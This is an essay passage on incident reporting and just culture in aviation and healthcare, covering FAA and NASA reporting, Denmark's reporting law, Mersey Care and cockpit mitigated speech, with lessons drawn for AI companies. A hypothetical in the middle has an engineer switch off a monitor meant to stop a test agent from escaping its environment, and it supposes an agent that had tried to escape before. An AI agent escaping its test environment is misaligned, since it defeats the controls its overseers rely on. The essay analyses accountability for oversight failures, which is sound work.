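He may need it because the FAA makes two different promises. One is that it won't seek the reports from NASA or use them to punish anybody, apart from those about crimes and accidents. This is a federal regulation. The other covers cases in which the FAA learns of a violation by some other route, for instance because a controller saw on radar that an aircraft was at the wrong altitude. The FAA may then still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not fine him or suspend his licence if he meets four conditions:

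- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacks the necessary competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when he knew or should have known about it.

For example, a pilot who sets the wrong altitude and climbs 1,000 feet too high can send in the form that evening and expect to keep his licence, but a pilot who deliberately flies low over a friend's house gets no protection from sending one.

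The FAA justifies the waiver by saying that filing a report shows a "constructive attitude", which tends to prevent later violations. Pilots also file to protect themselves, and they have a much stronger legal reason to report an error within 10 days if they think a controller noticed it than if they are sure nobody did. The waiver therefore probably does more to encourage reports of errors that show up on radar than of errors only the crew could know about. To hear about this second kind, NASA has to rely mostly on goodwill and the promise of confidentiality.

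### Who sends the reports

NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. In February 2026, a quieter month, NASA received 8,846 reports. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them and flight attendants sent 1,302, but controllers sent only 266 and mechanics 260.

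Most of these people reported to their airline's own programme, and the airline forwarded the report to NASA. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, estimates that 107,100 of about 126,000 aviation reports a year, or 85%, arrive this way. The people who made them were willing to tell their employer, and many had a promise of protection there as well. This weakens the filing's argument that reports keep coming because people can go to NASA and avoid both their employer and the regulator, though that may be true of private pilots, who have no airline programme.

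According to the filing, the system costs roughly $3 million a year, which is about $24 a report. NASA has issued over 8,150 safety alerts since the system began, about one for every 280 reports. The other reports are useful mainly when researchers look for patterns across many of them.

### Denmark before and after 2001

In the United States, protection and reporting grew together over decades, so it is hard to say how much one contributed to the other. The effect of protection is easier to estimate in Denmark, which changed its law on a particular date and had counts of reports from before the change.

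Before 2001, Danish air traffic controllers had to report every loss of separation (two aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow). If the controller was at fault, the report could lead to a fine or a suspended licence, and prosecutors had taken controllers to court. Pilots also filed reports, with no protection from prosecution or from the press, which could ask to see them. Christensen (2007), a director at the Danish aviation authority, says in the presentation *Learning from Incidents* that the freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal the reports' contents in 1997, and that it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

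In 2000 an interviewer on prime-time television asked the chairman of the controllers' union why Sweden, with about the same amount of civilian air traffic, had far more reports. The chairman said that controllers were not reporting losses of separation because they feared punishment and exposure. A parliamentary committee invited the union to explain, and in May 2001 parliament unanimously passed a law that took effect that August.

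Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which employs Denmark's air traffic controllers, describes the country's reporting law in a paper in *Second Workshop on the Investigation and Reporting of Incidents and Accidents* (Hayhurst and Holloway, 2003). Pilots, controllers and mechanics have to report a long list of events, and can be fined if they don't. If they report within 72 hours, nobody may prosecute or discipline them over the event. Revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or the effects of drink and drugs.

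The law also gives people a reason to report before someone else does. If a pilot reports a controller's error, the controller is protected as long as he has reported it too. A controller who stays silent is relying on the pilot to do the same, even though the pilot would risk a fine.

Naviair received 20 reports in the first 24 hours. The table gives the longer-term changes. The last comes from *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper Denmark presented to the United Nations' aviation agency.

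| What people reported | Before the law | After the law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All events reported by controllers | 15 in the last year | 980 in the first year |
| Losses of separation reported by controllers | about 15 a year | 40–50 a year |
| Flight safety events reported by pilots | baseline | more than 75% higher |

Nørbjerg warns against comparing the figures of 15 and 980 directly, because controllers previously reported only losses of separation and the new law required them to report much else. He prefers the comparison in the second row, which covers events that controllers had to report under both laws. Reports of those events roughly tripled, which is still a large increase but much smaller than the 65-fold rise in the first row.

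Aircraft are unlikely to have got too close three times as often, so Danish controllers were probably reporting more of these incidents. But other things changed besides protection from punishment. Naviair's managers wrote to every controller in support of the new system, and its investigators briefed them all. The company also set up a new investigation department, which tells people what became of their reports. In the American hospital surveys, such feedback was more closely associated with reporting than lenience was. Some of the increase in reports may be due to feedback or to the threat of a fine for not reporting.

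The rise in reports lasted. The Danish authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. The numbers should have fallen if controllers and pilots had reported a lot at first out of curiosity and then seen colleagues get into trouble.

Reports have also fallen after disclosures and prosecutions, which makes it more likely that fear of exposure and punishment matters a great deal. Danish reports halved after the disclosures of 1997. In the Netherlands in 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned their take-off at Amsterdam when they saw a Boeing 747 being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to the journalist Julian Moxon, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol says that the case halved the number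 of reports from controllers, so fear of prosecution evidently deters reporting even when no punishment follows.

Generalising from such cases, Dekker and Laursen write that reports increased hugely in every system that became confidential, and that they fall sharply or stop when a court threatens to expose the people who made them. One of their examples is Nørbjerg's account of Denmark, so their review partly repeats the Danish evidence. Organisations whose new systems failed are also less likely to have written about them. But the changes are large and in the expected direction, both when protection is introduced and when it breaks down, so it is reasonable to conclude that protecting people who report makes them report more.

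There is less evidence on whether reporting should be compulsory. Denmark introduced the duty to report and the protection for reporters together, so their effects are hard to separate. The American system is voluntary and also receives many reports. For AI, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports from individuals, and reports from the public.

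### What the promises leave out

None of these schemes forgives everything. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide written by people from airlines, regulators and Eurocontrol, says that a "no-blame" culture is neither feasible nor desirable. In its foreword, the psychologist James Reason estimates that in organisations which separate honest mistakes from culpable acts, only about 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are judged culpable. If so, these organisations can promise most people that reporting is safe and still punish those who are culpable.

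Both the American and the Danish rules exclude accidents as well as deliberate acts, so protection depends partly on luck. The crew who descended too early in October 1974 and the crew of Flight 514 made much the same error, but under the later American rules only the first crew could have earned a waiver. Excluding accidents makes practical sense because investigators will look into a crash whether or not anyone reports it, while they may never hear of a near miss. But an engineer who expects her employer to forgive an honest mistake regardless of its consequences is expecting more protection than these rules give pilots.

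Reporters who are protected from punishment can still face other consequences. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, says that Naviair may retrain a controller after a report, restrict the positions he works or withdraw his certification, as long as the purpose is safety and not discipline. Naviair's investigators may give managers a reporter's name if the report suggests diminished competence. A controller who suspects that his skills are declining still has a reason not to report, even though his reports would be among the most useful.

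The wording of a promise therefore matters. The *Roadmap* quotes the rules of Alaska Airlines, which generally promises not to discipline employees who take part in an error investigation. The exceptions include intentional disregard of safety, failure to report within a reasonable time (which the airline defines as 24 hours), and "a series of errors" that shows a lack of care. The airline defines a series as more than one error. Managers have discretion over how to apply this, and a cautious employee might well save her one safe report for something serious.

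New Zealand's aviation regulator was more lenient than the law. By 2004 it had applied just culture principles for four years, taking action only against people who had been reckless. But aviation law still made it an offence to be careless or to cause unnecessary danger, so pilots had no guarantee that later officials would be as lenient. The regulator thought the law was why many people hesitated to report, and wanted parliament to change it.

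The lenience in these schemes is thus mainly a legal promise with published conditions. It doesn't require colleagues to speak kindly to one another, and polite speech in cockpits has itself caused accidents. A pilot who dislikes the FAA and finds its inspectors rude can still file a report, because he knows that doing so can protect him from a penalty.

The European Union (2003) later adopted a directive that, like the Danish law, called for a compulsory, confidential and non-punitive reporting system. It did so because the accident rate had been fairly constant for a decade, so growing traffic could mean more accidents. Regulation 376/2014 replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015. It forbids employers to penalise staff on the basis of what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. *The Future of Safety Culture in European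 Air Traffic Management*, a white paper, notes that just culture still needs motivation and understanding within each organisation, even though European law requires it. The American regulator, the FAA, added another protection in October 2026, when it issued an order to shield certain safety information that industry groups share (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

### Promises that employers make

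The FAA's waiver covers fines and licences, but does not stop an airline from disciplining its own pilot. American airlines address this with Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), under which an airline, its employees' union and the FAA agree on how to treat people who report. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2007), the FAA began an experimental programme of this kind for its own air traffic technicians in spring 2007. An engineer at the pilots' union predicted that the transition would be interesting because the air traffic organisation had never worked in a non-punitive environment.

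A programme that depends on an agreement can end when the parties disagree, as several airlines' programmes did around 2008 when unions and managers clashed over discipline. Pilots at those airlines could still report to NASA and keep the FAA's waiver, but they no longer had their employer's promise of protection. The Danish protection is less vulnerable to labour disputes because only parliament can withdraw it.

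An airline programme is also the closer model for an AI company. An AI engineer has no licence for a regulator to suspend, so a waiver like the FAA's would not help her. If she is afraid to report, the reason is more likely her manager, her career or a secrecy agreement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal protection for whistleblowers alongside a system for reporting harm from AI. Legal protection would be harder for a company to abandon than its own promise.

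### Whether more reports mean fewer accidents

It is much harder to show that reporting prevents accidents. NASA calls the number of accidents ASRS has prevented "unknowable", but credits the system with helping to bring about several safety measures, including the 1981 rule that bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight.

The share of events that people report is uncertain. NASA receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft at the wrong altitude, and says these may be over half of all such events or only a small fraction. An official at Eurocontrol told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported.

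A fall in reports is as ambiguous here as it was on hospital wards. Reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's ASAP for smaller operators declined during the first half of 2025. According to AIN, the foundation suggested that safety might have improved or that winter weather had raised the earlier figures, but cautioned that employees might be taking part less. The foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events for the whole year. The foundation calls the downward trend encouraging but plans to watch for "reporting fatigue".

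Researchers could ignore the reports and count accidents, but there are too few of them. Suppose that a country has four serious airline accidents in an average decade, and that a new reporting scheme would prevent a quarter of them, which would be a great success. One would then expect three in the next decade. But if accidents happen independently and the scheme does nothing at all, the chance of three or fewer is

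e⁻⁴ (1 + 4 + 4²/2 + 4³/6) ≈ 0.43

so a decade with three accidents would tell us almost nothing. Airlines have also brought in better training and collision warnings over the same period, and any of these could account for a fall in accidents.

Less serious events are more common, so changes in their number should be easier to see. One example is the runway incursion, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway without permission. Severe incursions in the United States rose by 44% in 2025, while the total declined slightly (Ryan, 2026, *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025*). NASA received very large numbers of reports that year, so a high volume of reports doesn't guarantee safer runways. But these figures are not much help in judging whether reporting works, because nobody knows what would have happened with fewer reports, and a single year's figures may be a fluke.

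The Danish evidence is better. Soon after the new law took effect, an airliner hit a small jet on a runway in Milan. Naviair looked through its new reports and found that people had already reported 40 runway incursions in Denmark, none of which had done any harm. It set up a task force, which found ambiguous signs and lighting at Danish airports. The aviation authority ran a campaign on runway incursions in autumn 2002, and its analysis showed that the problem mainly involved leisure flying at a single airport, which had a complicated layout and many training flights.

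Christensen lists 23 incursions by Danish private aircraft in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006. The campaign may well have caused the jump in 2003 by making people more likely to report. The later fall is harder to explain as a loss of interest in reporting, because the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports of all kinds a year. It looks as though the reports alerted people to a hazard, which they then reduced. But the authority had no similar airport without a campaign to compare with, and the numbers are small. We also can't tell from the fall in incursions how many collisions, if any, the campaign prevented.

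## Mersey Care and the limits of a no-blame rule

Pilots and air traffic controllers who report incidents are protected mostly by regulators and parliaments. Mersey Care, a National Health Service (NHS) trust in the Liverpool area, had no such law to rely on when it concluded that its own procedures made staff afraid to speak up. The trust provides mental health and community care, some of it in high-security units, and had about 8,000 staff at more than 80 sites when researchers evaluated the changes it made. An AI company can likewise change how it treats mistakes without waiting for a new law.

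### From "who did it?" to "who is hurt?"

In 2014 Mersey Care had a notably high number of disciplinary cases. Managers often suspended staff while investigating an incident. The trust first tried to run this process better and faster, with more training in human resources, but by 2015 it could see this wasn't working. *Restorative Just Culture*, a February 2019 evaluation by Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, reports that the trust meant suspension as a neutral precaution, but staff took it as punishment. Half of the clinical staff said they felt inhibited from speaking out about adverse events. According to NHS England (2019), more than half of the people investigated had no case to answer.

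Amanda Oates became the trust's workforce director in January 2015. In *Amanda Oates, Mersey Care NHS Foundation Trust*, an interview with the health managers' union MiP, she admits that she did not at first see that the disciplinary process was harming staff. She thinks people lose touch with how their procedures work in practice as they rise through an organisation.

Managers at Mersey Care used to ask which rule someone had broken, how bad the breach was and what penalty it deserved. From 2016 the trust replaced this approach with restorative practice, which schools and youth justice systems also use. The questions became who is hurt, what they need, and whose job it is to meet that need.

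Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug. Under the old approach, a manager might have suspended her and checked whether she had followed the medicines policy. The restorative questions involve more people. The patient needs treatment and an apology, the family need to know what happened, and the nurse may be too shaken to work her next shift. Someone has to take responsibility for each of these needs. The nurse may be responsible for explaining to the family and her colleagues exactly how she picked up the wrong box, which holds her accountable without punishing her.

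Over 18 months the trust stopped suspending people unless there was evidence of a threat. It began reviewing incidents within 72 hours instead of five working days, and gave other staff the facts sooner to stop rumours. It also removed judgmental language from its policies. NHS England's *Just and learning culture central to improving care* (2021) explains that the trust became wary of words such as "hearing", "inquest" and even "wrong", and preferred to talk about times when care doesn't go to plan. This wording is kind to the person who made the mistake, but it risks conflict avoidance, since a busy reader may pass over "care did not go to plan" but would probably stop at "we gave him the wrong drug".

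The trust did not abolish blame. Managers still have guidance for deciding whether someone needs support or another intervention to work safely, and some disciplinary cases continued. NHS England also says some parts of the trust adopted the approach more readily than others.

### What the 2019 evaluation can show

Disciplinary and suspension cases in the trust's two operational units fell from 66 before the change to 37 after it. Reports of adverse events rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. Staff also asked for counselling an average of 378 times a year in 2016 and 2017, up from 283 in the two years before.

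The fall in cases mostly shows that managers did what the trust asked. If an employer tells its managers to stop suspending people, suspensions will fall whether or not anyone feels safer. The rise in reports is more interesting, but it started about two years before the change, and Kaur and colleagues do not separate the growth before the change from the growth after it. They also assume that the number of incidents stayed roughly constant, without a separate count to confirm it.

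The evaluators' estimate that the programme was worth about £2.5 million, or roughly 1% of the trust's costs, is weaker still. They found savings of about £5 million that coincided with the programme and assumed, to be cautious, that it was responsible for half. Most of the £5 million was in salaries. After corrections for inflation and acquisitions, the salary bill was £157 million in each of the two years before the change, then £143 million and £154 million, so most of the saving had disappeared by the second year. The savings that can be tied to gentler treatment of staff are much smaller, at about £50,000 a year for paid suspensions and £110,000 for sickness. Robert de Boer, one of the evaluators, and his colleague Kaptein have since described the evidence for the economic benefits of restorative just culture in general as "anecdotal".

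The study covers one trust and has no comparison group, so other changes could explain any of the results. Staff turnover fell, for instance, but it had been falling since early 2015, and the trust was also taking part in a national programme to retain staff.

The evaluation was not very independent either. Two of its five authors were Oates and the trust's chief executive, Joe Rafferty, and the holders of both posts were interviewed for it. Most of the other interviewees were senior staff, and the researchers did not interview frontline staff directly. According to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and another of the authors, agreed to help design the pilot, although the paper says the researchers had no role in putting the programme into practice. According to NHS England's case study, written before the evaluation, the trust and Dekker were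 preparing a study "highlighting the economic case for just culture", which suggests that they expected a favourable result.

The evaluation has no staff survey from before and after the change. Northumbria University later reported that the trust's scores for staff engagement and safety culture had improved in the NHS national survey, and that disciplinary investigations had fallen by 85% and suspensions by 95%. The university runs courses on restorative just culture with the trust, so it has an interest in the result. The trust had more than doubled its workforce, largely by acquiring other organisations, so many people who answered the later surveys were not working there at the time of the earlier ones.

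Reports at Mersey Care rose when the trust reduced the threat of discipline. If people reported only under that threat, reports should have fallen. However, the rise doesn't establish that restorative practice made staff report more.

### Slips, shortcuts and recklessness

The restorative questions help people decide what to do after an incident, but they don't settle whether anyone deserves punishment. The psychologist James Reason thought that an organisation had to decide this, and agree beforehand on the principles for deciding it. He argued in *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997) that a blanket amnesty would lack credibility with the workforce.

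Reason recommends a "substitution test", which he credits to Neil Johnston. The test is to imagine someone else with similar training and experience in the same situation, knowing only what the person knew at the time. If the substitute would probably have done the same, blame is inappropriate. Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, describes an anaesthetist who would pass. He meant to reverse a paralysing drug, but reached into a drawer where two vials had the same yellow caps and labels, and gave the patient more of the drug instead. The patient was unharmed, and blaming the anaesthetist would not have made the vials easier to tell apart. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake and that none of them had spoken out about it.

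David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American health care, sorts people's behaviour into three classes. ECRI's *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, guidance from an American patient safety organisation, gives each class its own response:

- Human error is an unintended slip or mistake. The manager consoles the person and changes the system so that the error is harder to make.
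- At-risk behaviour is a shortcut whose risk the person does not see, or wrongly thinks is small or justified. The manager coaches the person and removes whatever rewards the shortcut.
- Reckless behaviour is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The manager considers discipline.

This does not depend on the amount of harm. *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (Marx, 2001) describes a Texas hospital that gave nurses penalty points for medication errors, including 5 if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. A nurse with more than 55 points could lose her job. The hospital could therefore fire a careful nurse whose patient died but keep a nurse who made an error while drunk, as long as the patient was unharmed.

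To see how the two systems would work at an AI company, suppose an engineer is testing an agent over a weekend. A monitor reads the agent's commands and stops the test if the agent tries to leave its test environment, but the monitor slows the test and the results are due on Monday. She switches it off, meets the deadline, and on Tuesday reports what she did. As far as anyone knows, the agent did nothing alarming.

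Reason's decision tree begins with her intentions. She meant to switch off the monitor but meant no harm, so this isn't sabotage, and she was not drunk or ill. She did knowingly break a safety procedure, so the next question is whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If the monitor crashed every few hours and nobody was on duty to approve an exception, this is a system-induced violation. If the monitor worked and she could have asked for two more days, it is a possible reckless violation.

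Marx's classes depend more on what she thought the risk was. ECRI stresses that a person can knowingly break a rule without being reckless, because recklessness means disregarding a known *risk*. The table applies both systems to different versions of the story.

| What the engineer did and believed | Reason's tree | Marx's class and the response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She switched off the wrong monitor by accident | Blameless error, if a colleague might have done the same | Human error: console her and relabel the switch |
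| The monitor kept crashing, and she thought a second one was running | System-induced violation | At-risk: coach her and repair the monitor |
| The monitor worked, but she wrongly thought the agent too weak to escape | Possible reckless violation | At-risk: coach her |
| The monitor worked, and she knew the agent had tried to escape the week before | Possible reckless violation | Reckless: consider discipline |

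The systems lead to different outcomes when she sincerely thought the agent was harmless. Marx's is more lenient, but it depends on what she believed, which a manager can't easily check, whereas the state of the procedure is on record. Marx's approach also suits AI companies less well than hospitals. Capable people disagree about how dangerous AI models are, so a sincere sceptic could switch off one safeguard after another and never face more than coaching. A company could avoid this by announcing that it will treat switching off certain monitors as reckless. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx accepts that a hospital may do this for a particular safety check, but warns that staff will call its bluff if it then does nothing about breaches.

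The substitution test has a different weakness. If half of the engineer's team switch off the monitor before deadlines, a substitute would probably have done so too. This is a good reason not to single her out, but the same reasoning would excuse everyone on a team with low standards. Marx's primer reports that over half of maintenance mishaps at one American airline involved knowing violations of company policy, most of them habits the staff had developed without realising how much risk they added.

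Neither system takes into account whether she reported what she did, though the company may have no other way of finding out. Marx discusses a similar case. A hospital worker breaks the rules by labeling blood samples at the nurses' station, so that she can turn off a bright light that is annoying a patient. She puts that patient's name on someone else's blood, and the patient reacts badly to a transfusion. Marx asks whether she would have told the same story if she had expected punishment for deliberately breaking the rule. She might have said that she followed the procedure and had no idea how the mix-up happened, and the hospital would not have learned about the shortcut.

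The FAA would not waive a pilot's penalty for a deliberate violation, even if he reported it promptly. An AI company could reasonably be more lenient and count the engineer's report in her favor, even if she was reckless. It could also ask Mersey Care's questions. Perhaps nobody is hurt, but the security team now has to examine a weekend of unmonitored activity and needs her help. Whoever set the deadline should explain why it left no time to run the monitor.

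### Who should draw the line?

In *Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety*, the American doctors Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost (2009) argued that hospitals had become too reluctant to punish people who habitually ignore rules that they know and could easily follow. Their main example was handwashing. Wachter wrote on The Health Care Blog (2009) that staff at most hospitals cleaned their hands only 30–70% of the times they should, even with gel dispensers every few feet. He added that his own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his paperwork, but would do nothing if he didn't clean his hands for five years. Wachter and Pronovost argued that "no blame" is a tool for making care safer, not a moral principle, and that it is the wrong tool for habitual rule-breaking.

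They proposed penalties only under strict conditions. The problem must be important, and there must be strong evidence that the safety practice reduces harm. Staff must have learned about the practice and the evidence for it, and must know what the hospital will hold them to. The hospital must also have made the practice easy to follow and set up a fair way of checking that staff follow it.

A gentle culture can make this kind of carelessness harder to deal with. Wachter (2012), in *Personal accountability in healthcare*, writes that doctors learn to be collegial and avoid confrontation. He cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of doctors said they had a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague, but a third of those who knew of such a colleague had not reported them. He adds that American hospitals have disciplined nurses for recklessness while sparing doctors, who could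 take their patients elsewhere. An AI company may be tempted to spare a researcher whom its competitors want to hire.

Dekker and Hugh (2010) replied that penalties don't work. In a two-year study of a large facility, they wrote, penalties led people to hide bad behaviour instead of deterring it, and intervention by peers did more to change it. They also asked who gets to decide which acts are blameworthy. Another doctor, Harry Peled, pointed out in the same journal that experts had urged intensive care units to keep patients' blood sugar tightly controlled, until a trial found that this caused extra deaths. A hospital that punished doctors for ignoring that advice would have punished the ones who were right. Few safety practices at AI companies have evidence as good as that for handwashing, so Wachter and Pronovost's own conditions would rule out many penalties there.

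Wachter and Pronovost agreed to start with a few simple, well-supported practices. They admitted that colleagues avoid informing on each other, especially when penalties are at stake, but thought hospitals could check compliance by other means, including video and secret observers. This answer works better for rules whose violations can be detected without anyone reporting them. A company whose logs automatically record who switches off a monitor loses little information by punishing people who do so recklessly, but it loses much more by punishing something that only the person responsible could reveal, such as ignoring an odd test result.

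Dekker's question about who decides goes back to his 2008 article, where he argues that no act is culpable in itself and that people make it so by choosing one way of describing it. He gives the example of a surgeon who moved from Britain to New Zealand and faced manslaughter charges after three patients died. One could describe the deaths as a crime, as a failure to check a foreign surgeon's skills, or as the result of a hospital giving him only medical students to help him operate. Each description leads to a different remedy. Dekker says that terms like "negligence" and "reasonable care" do not settle whether an act is culpable, because someone still has to judge what is reasonable.

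Dekker is right that someone has to answer Reason's and Marx's questions, and that it matters who does. If the engineer's manager set the impossible deadline, he has an obvious reason to call her reckless rather than find that the system induced the violation. Dekker suggests that a separate safety department, advised by the engineer's peers, could handle such cases. The rules would still be necessary, because peers also disagree, and an engineer deciding whether to report needs some idea of what they will say.

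### The prosecution of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

An employer with a fair procedure can't stop a court from reaching its own verdict. In February 2011 a six-year-old boy, Jack Adcock, died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, the trainee paediatrician who treated him, had not recognised how ill he was. She had recently come back from maternity leave and was covering for absent colleagues. A computer failure delayed test results, and her consultant was away for much of the day. In 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended prison sentence.

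Different bodies then disagreed about how severe her sanction should be. A medical tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and appealed. In January 2018 the High Court ordered her removal from the medical register, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

British doctors in training write reflections on their cases, including their mistakes, in an electronic portfolio. Many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's reflections against her, although the organisation that supported her defence said that the jury never saw her portfolio. Because of this belief, some doctors said that they would write less candidly or stop recording mistakes.

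Doctors' statements about what they would do are weaker evidence than a count of what they wrote, but people in aviation have acted on the same fear. Reports from Dutch air traffic controllers halved after a prosecution. In New Zealand, prosecutors obtained the cockpit voice recording from a 1995 crash that killed four people, to use against the pilots. According to Dekker, other pilots soon began disabling their recorders, and the country changed its law to restrict the use of recordings.

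In 2018, a British government review of the wider implications of the Bawa-Garba case recommended that the General Medical Council (GMC) lose its power to demand doctors' reflective notes. The GMC said it would not ask for the notes when investigating a doctor, but courts can still demand them. An AI company that asks engineers for frank accounts of their mistakes likewise can't promise that no court will ever read those accounts, but it can tell the engineers who inside the company will read them and what those people may do with them.

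## Warnings too polite to be heard: Air Florida 90 and the shuttle Columbia

A promise not to punish people may persuade them to speak up, but it doesn't help if they word their warnings so mildly that nobody acts. On January 13, 1982, the first officer of Air Florida Flight 90 told his captain several times during takeoff from Washington National Airport that something looked wrong, but the captain continued. About a minute after the first warning, the Boeing 737 hit a bridge and fell into the frozen Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people on board and four people in vehicles on the bridge.

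### What the first officer said

Ground staff had finished clearing ice from the aircraft nearly 50 minutes before takeoff, and snow had been falling on it ever since. The NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982) describes two mistakes that together caused the crash. The crew took off with snow or ice on the wings, which regulations forbade, and they did not turn on the system that heats the engine inlets. Ice blocked a pressure sensor in each engine, so the main thrust gauges showed the intended 2.04 while the engines produced thrust equivalent to only 1.70.

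The first officer talked a lot about ice while they waited. He saw a quarter to half an inch of snow on his wing, and called deicing "a losing battle" that gave "a false feeling of security". In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Ute Fischer quotes him suggesting that they check the tops of the wings again. The captain replied that they would get to go in a minute. Fischer and Judith Orasanu treat these remarks as warnings that the captain failed to take seriously. But the first officer had also said that the wingtips would "shuck all that other stuff" once they picked up speed, and the NTSB believed that both men had accepted the snow as tolerable. Their conversation sounds at least as much like shared complacency as a warning.

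The first officer's remarks on the runway are clearer. He was flying the takeoff, and the captain was supposed to watch the engine instruments. As the power came up, the first officer said, "that don't seem right, does it?" A few seconds later he said it was not right. "Yes it is, there's eighty," the captain answered, meaning they had reached 80 knots. The first officer disagreed again ("Naw, I don't think that's right") and got no reply. About nine seconds later he said maybe it was right. The captain called out 120 knots, and the first officer said, "I don't know."

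The plane reached 120 knots about 23 seconds after the copilot's first remark. The NTSB calculated that it could still have stopped safely on the runway at that speed, so he stopped objecting while there was still time to abort the takeoff.

The NTSB concluded that the first officer had clearly expressed his doubt but had not been assertive, and that a firmer statement might have prompted the captain to stop. It also named the captain's failure to respond as a direct cause of the accident. People who knew the first officer said he would not hesitate to speak up if he knew that something specific was wrong. In this case he didn't know, because the thrust gauges were on target and he could have learned why the takeoff felt odd only from the other engine instruments, which read low. He may have been describing his state of mind accurately when he said "I don't know."

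A crew can reject a takeoff on suspicion and analyse the problem afterwards, but the airline's manuals gave the first officer little help. Pilots were supposed to call out "engine failure", "engine fire" or "takeoff warning". The manuals had no standard words for a reading that looked wrong and no written procedure for rejecting a takeoff over any other anomaly, and they left the decision to stop to the captain "ALONE".

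### Mitigated speech in accident recordings

Linguists call indirect or tentative wording that softens a statement *mitigated speech*. "Close the window" is direct, "Would you close the window?" is mitigated, and "Would you mind closing the window, please?" is more mitigated still. The first officer's "does it?" is also mitigation, since it turns an observation into a request for agreement.

NASA commissioned research on whether such wording affects what crews do. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, divided the cockpit recordings from eight airline accidents into 1,725 utterances. They rated how softened each one was on a four-point scale from aggravated to highly mitigated. To check the scale, they had six airline professionals rate 31 utterances. The professionals agreed with the researchers 80% of the time, which just met the researchers'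 standard.

The table gives Goguen and colleagues' main results on softening, all statistically significant. They report a *t* statistic, which compares the difference between two averages with the variation expected by chance. If *n* is the total number of utterances, the averages must differ by at least 2*t*/√*n* standard deviations.

| Finding | Utterances | *t* | Smallest possible difference, in standard deviations |
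| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests to superiors were more softened than requests to subordinates | 254 | 2.01 | 0.25 |
| New topics that nobody took up were more softened than those that someone did | 266 | 2.49 | 0.31 |
| Suggestions the captain did not adopt were more softened than those he did | 62 | 2.41 | 0.61 |
| Requests were less softened once the crew recognised an emergency | 278 | 3.46 | 0.42 |

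The largest difference was for suggestions, which is also the result closest to what happened on Flight 90. But politeness may not be why captains ignored the softened suggestions. People hedge when they are unsure, so these may have been worse suggestions that the captains were right to turn down. The 62 suggestions also came from only eight crews, so one very polite first officer with one very stubborn captain could account for a lot of the difference. Goguen and colleagues had no recordings of uneventful flights for comparison. Flight 90 was also one of the eight accidents, so its recording is not separate evidence for their conclusion.

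Goguen and colleagues counted an emergency as recognised only when the whole crew, including the captain, was attending to it. If people speak plainly mainly after that point, they are still hinting before the captain has noticed the problem, when a warning is most useful. Another of the eight recordings is from a United Airlines flight that circled near Portland, Oregon, in 1978 while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. When the captain planned on another fifteen minutes, the flight engineer said that this would "really run us low on fuel here". Somebody answered, "Right." About 25 minutes later the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The engineer had stated the problem quite plainly but had not told the captain to land.

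### How captains and first officers word the same warning

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, avoided some of these problems by giving every pilot the same situations. They asked 157 male pilots from three American airlines to read eight short descriptions of incidents in which the other pilot had made a mistake, and to write down exactly what they would say. The 69 captains read about errors by a first officer, and the 88 first officers read about the same errors by a captain. In one incident, the other pilot is flying towards a thunderstorm 25 miles ahead. The researchers sorted the pilots' requests into six kinds.

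| Kind of request | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Command | "Turn 30° right." |
| Statement of the crew's obligation | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Suggestion to the crew | "Let's go around the weather." |
| Query | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Preference | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Hint | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |

Fischer reports that captains mostly gave commands, three times as often as first officers did, while first officers mostly gave hints, three times as often as captains did. Both groups became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of the captains' requests, and direct requests (the first three kinds in the table) rose from 24% to 47% of the first officers'. Even in the dangerous situations, first officers chose hints most often.

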